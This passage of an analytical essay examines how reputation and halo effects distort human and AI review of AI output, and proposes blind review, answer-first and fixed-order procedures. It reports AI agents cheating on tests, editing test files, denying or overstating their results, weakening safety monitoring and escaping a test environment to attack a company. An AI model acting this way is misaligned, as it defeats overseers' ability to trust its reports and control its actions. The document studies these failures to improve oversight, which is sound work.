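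It is reasonable to suspect the test more when a stronger model fails. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a key to 1,000 yes-or-no questions are wrong, and that the model's errors are independent of the key's:

| Model's accuracy | Model wrong, key right | Key wrong, model right | Share of apparent failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 19 | 29 | 60% |
| 60% | 388 | 18 | 4% |

But if a grader assumes a model is 98% accurate on these questions because of its record in mathematics, when its accuracy on them is 60%, they will expect errors in the answer key to explain about 240 of its 406 apparent failures, when they explain only 18.

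The grader can ask a qualified person to solve a question without seeing the model's answer or the answer key. If the person can't solve it with the information given, the question may be faulty. The grader can also read the record of the model's work to see whether a tool failed, and check whether the scoring software rejected a correct answer because of its format. Checking whether other models gave the same answer is less helpful, because models often share mistakes.

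Passes can be misleading too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. When no instruction forbade cheating, the models cheated in 37.1% of their passes, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. They passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating, including one by NIST, the US standards agency, that found it in 0.3% of attempts. That figure is not directly comparable with the 37.1%, which is a share of passes rather than of all attempts, and the models and set-ups also differed. It is debatable whether a model that looks up an answer has cheated if nobody told it not to, and the test's designers might be at fault for leaving the answer within reach. Either way, the pass doesn't show that the model can solve the problem.

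Graders who recheck only a model's failures will inflate its score. Suppose a famous model and a lesser-known one each pass 80 of 100 questions. For each model, graders failed four correct answers and passed four that were wrong or the result of cheating, so both should still score 80. If the famous model's failures surprise the graders and they recheck only those, its score will rise to 84 while the other model's stays at 80. Every correction would be accurate, but the four-point lead would come entirely from the choice of what to recheck.

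### Approving what agents do

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. A user wants the agent to finish a job but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent can produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than the user can read them, so the user gets tired and approves requests without much thought. Over time, users may also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes.

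Approving work without checking it could feed back into training. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training on such approvals then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next user even less likely to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, if approval is the training target but no longer means that someone has checked the work.

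This is a position paper based on earlier research, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". Wen and colleagues' experiment supports one step of the loop, in which poor ratings lead to more persuasive errors, but it did not involve agents or tired users. The loop also requires developers to use approvals in training. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from AI models, which would weaken the loop but also give people fewer chances to correct a model.

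Their explanation relies mainly on fatigue and lost skill. But a well-rested supervisor who overestimates an agent could send the same misleading signal, and more rest would not correct it.

Approvals can also influence how much freedom an agent gets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations relax approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability, and that they match oversight to an action's risk and how easily it can be reversed. This is sensible, since nobody can approve every step of a long task. But an agent with an uneven capability profile might be given more freedom because it fixes code well, and then change a customer database, which it may do less reliably.

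The record may also look better than the agent's real performance. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. If supervisors refuse 13.6% of the harmful requests, as testers did in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, and nobody discovers the rest, the record will show about three harmful requests instead of 20. The agent will appear to have been safe 99.7% of the time rather than 98%, and supervisors may then require fewer approvals.

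### From good work to good conduct

A supervisor may also assume that a competent model will behave well, following its instructions and reporting honestly what it did. The judges of the aviation cadets may have made a similar assumption, since their ratings of intelligence and character were closely correlated. Greater ability could improve or worsen an AI model's conduct. A more capable model has less need to cheat because it can finish more tasks honestly, but it can also find more ways to cheat.

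Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. These are some of its results, including several reported by Faisal:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
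| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test has only 25 scenarios, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Competence may still be some evidence of good conduct. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. But conduct can vary between versions and between tests. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best on a separate test of whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

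A model can also excel at a task and still cheat at it. Buntz reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026) that OpenAI's own safety report acknowledged that the model sometimes cheats. A low cheating rate may not carry over to harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

Honest reporting is a separate part of good conduct. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

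Exaggeration is harder to classify. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The models also overstated their results. This could be poor conduct, or poor judgment if the models couldn't tell how weak their evidence was. The record of their work could help supervisors tell which it was. If a model noted that an experiment had failed and then reported a success, the claim would be hard to excuse as a mistake.

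### Can misconduct be benign?

Also in October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, the company said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. On the benign reading, the agent has no aim beyond its task, but it has learned to finish tasks and keeps going when it should stop and ask.

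Some evidence supports this reading. If agents cheat because they are determined to finish, they should cheat more when an honest solution is out of reach. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found more cheating on harder tasks. In 72% of the cheating episodes it recorded, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often that the shortcut was legitimate problem-solving. Some misconduct may therefore come from misunderstanding what is allowed. In the audit Kouremetis describes, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would count as failure.

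The remaining 8.5% is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Persistence also doesn't easily explain a false denial. The denial may not have been a deliberate lie, though, since Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of what drove their actions. One test would be to repeat a task and count an honest "I couldn't do this" as a success. If the agent stops breaking the rules, over-persistence becomes a more likely explanation. If it keeps breaking them with nothing to gain, the benign explanation becomes much less plausible.

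Even if the benign reading is correct, a supervisor should expect more misconduct whenever a task is difficult, because over-persistence is, in Weiner's terms, a lasting internal cause. Over-persistence can also do serious harm. Faisal reports that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test.

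### Whether AI reviewers share the problem

An AI reviewer won't get bored after fifty approvals, but it can still be swayed by things other than the quality of the work. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) found that adding fake references to answers could sway both human and AI judges, an effect called authority bias. A judge that trusts a reference without checking it makes much the same mistake as a peer reviewer who favors a paper because its author won a Nobel prize.

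AI judges can also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models gave their own summaries higher scores than other summaries that people considered equally good. The preference became stronger when models were trained to recognise their own writing better. This may not be a halo effect, because a model might just prefer a familiar style. Either way, a developer who uses a model to grade its successor could get inflated scores. All the models in both studies are now several generations old.

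AI judges do well when the fault is obvious. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, for example by editing the files that tested their code. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, which is the hardest kind to explain away. But Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating.

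Researchers could adapt Huber and colleagues' experiment with the laureate and the novice to test whether AI judges respond to reputation. They could give a judge the same flawed work under the name of a leading model, an obscure model or no model. If the judge found fewer faults under the leading model's name, replacing human reviewers with AI would not remove the halo effect.

### If models become less uneven

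The problem could disappear as capability profiles become smoother. If a model were equally good at everything, a supervisor would be right to judge all its work by its mathematics. The jaggedness index did fall between two Gemini models, but that comparison used only two tasks.

Progress could also make capability profiles more uneven. Morris and colleagues suggest that training models on tasks with checkable answers may have this effect, because it improves performance on specific goals. An even profile is also hard to confirm when some abilities are difficult to measure. A supervisor who sees the gaps close in mathematics, code and visual puzzles still has to guess whether they have closed in research planning.

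Smoother profiles would make it more reasonable to generalise from one task to another, but they wouldn't solve the problem of complacency.

### If automatic checks replace human judgment

Another objection is that supervisors will have less to judge as software takes over the checking. This is convincing where a check covers everything that matters. A computer verified every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Claude's or Alpöge's reputation. People only had to make sure the computer was checking the right statement.

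Most checks cover much less. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the automatic checks, and Wen and colleagues' model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. In both cases, someone still had to judge whether the tests were good enough. High expectations can impair that judgment too, since a supervisor who admires a model may take a passed check as confirmation and look no further.

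Automatic checks can still help by leaving people more time for work that software can't check. But supervisors get the least feedback on that work, so they will have trouble learning whether their judgment is any good.

### If the supervisors are professionals

Finally, many of the experiments used students or paid online participants, and professionals have more knowledge and more at stake. Knowledge did help in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing the subject may protect people better than being used to the tool.

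Professionals make these mistakes too, including the recruiters who became less careful with a better AI and the auditors who tolerated inconsistent accounts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Professionals can also make the opposite mistake, like the radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

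Professional supervisors may also have to judge work outside their own field. An AI model can move from code to contract law in one conversation, but the programmer supervising it is an expert only in code. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task lies slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

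## Review procedures that keep reputation out of the judgment

Most of the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study denied that liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, so telling supervisors to ignore a model's reputation is unlikely to help much. A review procedure can instead control what supervisors know and when they learn it.

### Hiding who did the work

Many universities mark exams by candidate number so that graders don't know whose work they are reading. Double-blind peer review of academic papers similarly hides authors' and reviewers' names from each other.

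The experiment with a Nobel laureate's manuscript showed how much a name can matter for one paper. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) measured the effect across a computer science conference. Four reviewers read each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. For example, if a reviewer who couldn't see it had a 25% chance of recommending a paper from a top company, one who could would have a 41% chance.

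Some of this difference may come from which reviewers got which papers. Reviewers at the conference bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see the names favoured papers from top institutions. They may have chosen papers because they knew the authors' earlier work, while the other reviewers chose by topic. *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* reports that a randomised trial by the British Ecological Society also found less bias when authors were anonymous. But UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a large field study in which the effect of anonymity on fairness was more complicated than many people expect.

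Anonymity also has drawbacks. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because names were hard to hide and partly because reviewers lost useful information, such as an author's conflicts of interest. A reviewer can get most of the benefit of both anonymity and the author's record by writing down a verdict before learning the author's name.

If all the drafts for a voter guide come from Claude, the editor knows their source. A colleague could hide it by mixing in entries by a weaker model and a freelance writer, putting all the entries in the same format, and revealing who wrote what only after the editor has marked them. The editor would then have to judge each date without knowing whether a famous model had supplied it.

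The evidence for mixing comes mainly from peer review, and mixing may be harder to do well with AI because anyone who uses Claude every day may recognise its style. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. The colleague can ask the editor to guess who wrote each entry, and the disguise worked if the guesses are no better than chance.

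Mixing also takes time and changes what the editor expects. Suppose Claude gets 2% of entries wrong, the other writers get 20% wrong, and half the entries are Claude's. An editor who knows only the overall error rate of 11% will be too suspicious of Claude's entries and too trusting of the rest. Mixing is acceptable for an occasional audit of the quality of Claude's entries, but it is a poor way to produce a weekly voter guide.

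Hiding the source can't protect a reviewer from work that is persuasive in itself. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment didn't know which version of the model had written each answer, and they still accepted many wrong ones.

### Why one conference put the names back

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, required double-blind review in its 2026 *Call for Papers* so that reviewers could reach an initial judgment "without bias". For 2027, the organisers are experimenting with public submissions that carry their authors' names. Each person may be an author on at most five submissions, and each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

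STOC made the change because of AI. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, it is now much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The organisers want authors to stand behind their work and be able to answer questions about it at the conference. Naming authors also makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and reviewers can run a public paper through an AI model without breaching confidentiality. The organisers thought they would probably receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC has since listed 1,665.

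The organisers are giving up some protection against bias in exchange for accountability. None of these reasons implies that names have stopped biasing reviewers, and if reviewers behave as they did in Tomkins and colleagues' experiment, famous authors will benefit. The organisers also suggest that every paper include a paragraph on how its authors used AI, so reviewers will often know which model was used, and that model's reputation could affect them too.

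The video could create its own halo effect. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This makes sense for a conference that needs good speakers, but Malouff and colleagues found that a student's good talk also raised the marks for their written work. Reviewers could avoid this by scoring the paper before watching the video.

### Judging one part at a time

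A grader who loved a student's first essay in an exam may be generous to the second, so even an anonymous student can benefit from a halo. One remedy is to mark every student's answer to the first question before reading anyone's answer to the second. By the time the grader returns to a student, they have read dozens of other answers and may not remember how good that student's first one was.

This works less well for a single AI model, because only one system is being judged. An editor who checks the registration deadlines for all thirty districts and then reads all thirty sets of candidate biographies still knows that Claude wrote everything. But checking in this order prevents an excellent biography from lending credibility to the date printed beside it, and makes a run of wrong dates easier to notice.

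Giving each domain its own reviewer goes further, because a reviewer who sees only the dates never learns how good the biographies are. If different people had assessed the strategy and the accounts in O'Donnell and Schultz's audit experiments, a favourable view of one couldn't have made anyone lenient about the other. Separate reviewers can also stick to subjects they know. But they will all have heard about the Riemann hypothesis, so this procedure does little to counter a reputation that comes from the news.

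Dennis found that grades agreed more within a section than between sections, which gives some reason to expect that dividing up a document for review will help. The finding also suggests that a reviewer who scores one paragraph for both accuracy and clarity may still let one score influence the other, however carefully the organiser divides the document.

The main drawback is that no reviewer sees the whole guide. One reviewer may approve a page that gives the election date as 3 November while another approves a deadline that only makes sense for a different date. Someone still has to read the complete guide, preferably after the reviewers have recorded their verdicts.

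### Answering before the machine does

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the machine's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", interventions that make people think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. The forcing designs made others answer first and then decide whether to change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The results below are for identifying the ingredient:

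| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, although people would have done better on those questions with no AI. Across all questions it made no significant difference, probably because people also used good advice less. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% of the time with forcing.

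On these rough figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. A supervisor whose system was 98% accurate at physics and 60% accurate on election rules should use forcing only for the election rules. The 5-point loss is too uncertain to make 21% a reliable threshold, and the threshold should be lower where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

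The experiment also can't show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking, since the three designs did not differ significantly.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 when the suggestion appeared immediately. They also trusted and liked the system slightly less, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports Buçinca's stronger view that participants disliked the interventions. It also quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who thinks professionals in high-stakes work may accept obstacles that would make consumers abandon a product. Satisfaction ratings are a risky basis for choosing a design, because the participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

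In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of answering first, with no other change in procedure, on professionals using a real AI tool. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but they considered the AI less useful.

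The radiologists who answered first also rarely changed a diagnosis when the AI disagreed, which is a problem because the AI was more accurate than they were. Answering first had protected them from the AI's errors, but it also left them reluctant to give up their own wrong answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion than the radiologists who had seen its results from the start.

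A procedure could fix this by sending every disagreement to a third person or an official source. The 90% accurate supervisor and 98% accurate system in the earlier example, whose errors were independent, would disagree on about 116 of 1,000 questions. If someone looks up the right answer to those questions, about 2 errors will remain, compared with 20 if the supervisor had accepted all the system's answers. More errors would remain if the supervisor and system shared mistakes, and the supervisor has to answer all 1,000 questions.

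There is less evidence that cognitive forcing helps people review longer AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with errors added by the researchers. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but not significantly less often than those who did neither. The paper's adjusted analysis associates the assumption questions with less accurate feedback than no questions. The raw results point the other way, although the paper describes the two as consistent. So it isn't clear that the questions helped.

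### When the reviewer has no answer to write down

Nobody could have written their own proof of the Riemann hypothesis to compare with Claude's, and reviewers can't produce their own version of much of the other work people most want AI to do. A reviewer can still commit to something in advance, for example by listing the experiments any good research plan would include or by solving a small special case. But these commitments are easier to reinterpret afterwards than a recorded answer.

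Forensic scientists use a procedure that is less demanding for the reviewer, which is to work in a fixed order. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. Official investigators found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error, with examiners reading features of Mayfield's print into the print from the scene. According to Itiel Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working in a fixed order.

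In linear sequential unmasking, examiners study the print from the crime scene and record its distinctive features before they see the suspect's print. They must document any later change to this first analysis, and the procedure limits which changes they may make, as *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains. An expanded version, which also covers other kinds of information, starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*.

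A reviewer of AI output could follow a similar order. The editor would read the state's election page and note the deadline and any ambiguity in it, then read Claude's entry, and only then look at Claude's explanation and stated confidence. When there is no answer to look up, the reviewer could describe what the data show before reading the model's interpretation. The reviewer would look at the model's name and benchmark scores last.

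The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for this remedy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, covering 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias influenced examiners. A machine's confidence score can also bias people. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a perpetrator's face and three candidates that a face-recognition system had supposedly picked out. Participants thought the candidate with a high confidence score looked most like the perpetrator, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. This is a good reason to hide such scores at first, but the experiment did not test whether hiding them makes decisions more accurate.

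Working in a fixed order is also slower, and someone has to decide which information is relevant and keep the rest from the reviewer. A case manager can easily do this in a laboratory, but it is awkward for one person at a chat window, where the answer, the explanation and the model's name all appear together.

### Removing human-like cues

A developer could help by removing features from that window that encourage users to judge a machine as they would a person, such as a name, a face and text that appears as if someone were typing. In Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" experiment, fewer people adopted an AI for every task when it had none of these features. Buçinca and colleagues mention that robotics researchers similarly suggest avoiding features that make robots seem human.

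This change is easy to make, and the black-box experiment tested it on people deciding when to use an AI. But it is meant to stop users from assuming that a machine's abilities go together the way a person's do, and it doesn't hide the machine's record. Users who see a plain grey window labelled "GPT-6.2 Astra" still know that they are dealing with one of the strongest models available. A plainer design may also make a product less pleasant, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it.

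### Checks that ignore the author

A reviewer's opinion of the author matters least when a computer can do the checking. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the day after its release, though nobody could have read its 17 million lines in a day.

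The certification rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties and in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

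Only the first of these checks required human judgment about the mathematics. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that 2 of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim and the rest support it. It hardly matters who ran the other checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) used Claude Code to run his. Claude was running separate programs, and other people obtained the same proof file. Using Claude would be worrying if it had been giving an opinion of its own proof.

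Checkers can have bugs, and AI models found several in Lean and competing systems in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls fears that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen a model try this unless asked. He also built one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

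People still have to make sure that the formal statement says what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way to write it in Lean is

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N},\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n+b^n \ne c^n$$

But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone wrote the theorem for $n = 3$ only, Lean would accept a correct proof without revealing that the other cases were missing.

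Such gaps occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, the halo effect may lead a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" to credit the whole paper with a check that covered only part of it.

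Reading the statement can be a big job. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because its statement was already in a library that experts had checked. Running the checks can also take a lot of computing power. Xena reports that checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

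Most work has no formal statement to prove, but simpler automatic checks also work the same way regardless of the author. A short program could compare every deadline in the voter guide with a state's official database, and it would flag a wrong date whether Claude or a freelancer had written it. Someone would first have to decide whether the guide's deadlines are for registering by mail or in person, because if they choose the wrong one, every date can pass the check and still be wrong.

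## Review procedures that test the reviewer and record errors by domain

A team can measure how many of a model's errors its reviewers miss by including known errors in the work they review. Hiding the model's name from reviewers doesn't measure this. The team also needs to know which tasks the errors come from, because a model with an uneven capability profile may need little checking on one task and a complete check on another.

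### A record for each domain

A record by domain can be a table with a row for each kind of task. Every week someone picks a few outputs at random from each domain, checks them against a reliable source, and enters the results with the date and the model's version. The selection has to be random because a record based on complaints contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Reviewers read the relevant row before they start work.

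In 2023, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested a similar idea by giving people short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them spot more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

The main drawback is that this takes many checks. If one of 20 checked answers in a domain was wrong, the true error rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%, at 95% confidence. An editor who kept a separate row for each state's election dates would have very few checks in each row, but combining dates and budget figures in one row would hide the fact that the dates were worse. The rows also go out of date when the developer releases a new model.

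Two recent experiments suggest that information about a system's weaknesses can help less than one would hope. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some participants had first seen how slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the AI's assessment. Their judgments about individual assessments were better calibrated as a result, but their trust in the system as a whole was not. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers didn't tell participants the correct diagnoses.

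Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed warnings on 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI model that was wrong on half of them. Highlighting the words the model was unsure about made people agree with it more. Showing its uncertainty about each step of its reasoning made them check other sources less. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. A record of errors by domain should be more trustworthy than these displays, because it comes from checked answers rather than the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. But reviewers might also treat an official-looking record as a substitute for checking.

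People may keep following a machine even when they know it makes mistakes. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes 40 students who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. They thought almost one in five of its instructions was wrong, when the true rate was 6%. Yet on average they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though gauges on the same screen, which they knew were always right, contradicted it. A record of errors is therefore more likely to help if it triggers a fixed action. For example, a team could require editors to look up every item in any domain with an error rate above 5%.

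### Sending people the cases where they can help

A team can also let an AI reviewer decide the cases it is confident about and give people the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it reached the same verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones could be smaller.

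The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. When people saw only the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were up to 86% accurate where the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. This is a good reason to show reviewers a model's sources and withhold its conclusions.

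With sources-only help, people and AI together reached 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first. By then the sources no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A team that adopts this kind of help would have to keep testing whether its reviewers still benefit.

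Dividing the work between people and a model achieved much less across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right, and the best division of cases got 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell whether this difference was real. A perfect division would have reached about 78%, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all questions. However, the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance.

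Dividing the work by each side's record in a domain, rather than by confidence, would hardly have helped here. People beat the model on only one of the eight question sets in this comparison, by one question out of 60, so sending them that whole set would have added one correct answer in 952. Dividing work by domain helps only if people are clearly better than the model in some domain, as they might be if the team used specialists. These participants were members of the public, and some of the questions were at doctoral level.

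Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two likeliest answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. In another version, the model broke each question into smaller ones and people answered those it found difficult. This helped with finding facts but failed completely at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was being deceptive.

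### Practising on the system's failures

Reviewers could also see a system fail in training, before they have to catch its failures in real work. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some saw the aid fail to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail. Later, those who had seen it fail monitored more closely for missing alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and followed wrong ones just as often.

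The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect on the diagnoses. In a related experiment, also with 24 people, encountering rare failures in training did make people check an aid's recommendations more thoroughly. Still, a team should not assume that practice on one kind of error will carry over to another. An editor who has practised on Claude's wrong dates may be no better at noticing when it misrepresents a candidate. The training needs examples from every domain, and someone has to replace them as models change.

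To test whether explaining the problem would help, Skitka's research group had 144 students fly a simulator, alone or in pairs, with an aid that gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they had to. A third group also learned about the errors people tend to make with automation and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
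|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect. The explanation also didn't help crews catch problems the aid failed to mention, and even the crews who heard it followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It takes little enough effort to be worth giving, but a team that relied on it alone would still miss many errors.

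Judgments of quality may need a different kind of training. In frame-of-reference training, raters score sample performances, compare their scores with ones that experts have agreed on, and discuss the differences. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sylvia Roch and colleagues found that this makes ratings of people's work more accurate. A team could do the same with ten of Claude's candidate summaries, including some that read well but misstate a position, although the evidence for the method concerns ratings of people, not AI output. The trainer should not tell raters to make their scores for different qualities less alike, because a summary can be both accurate and well written.

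### Planting known errors

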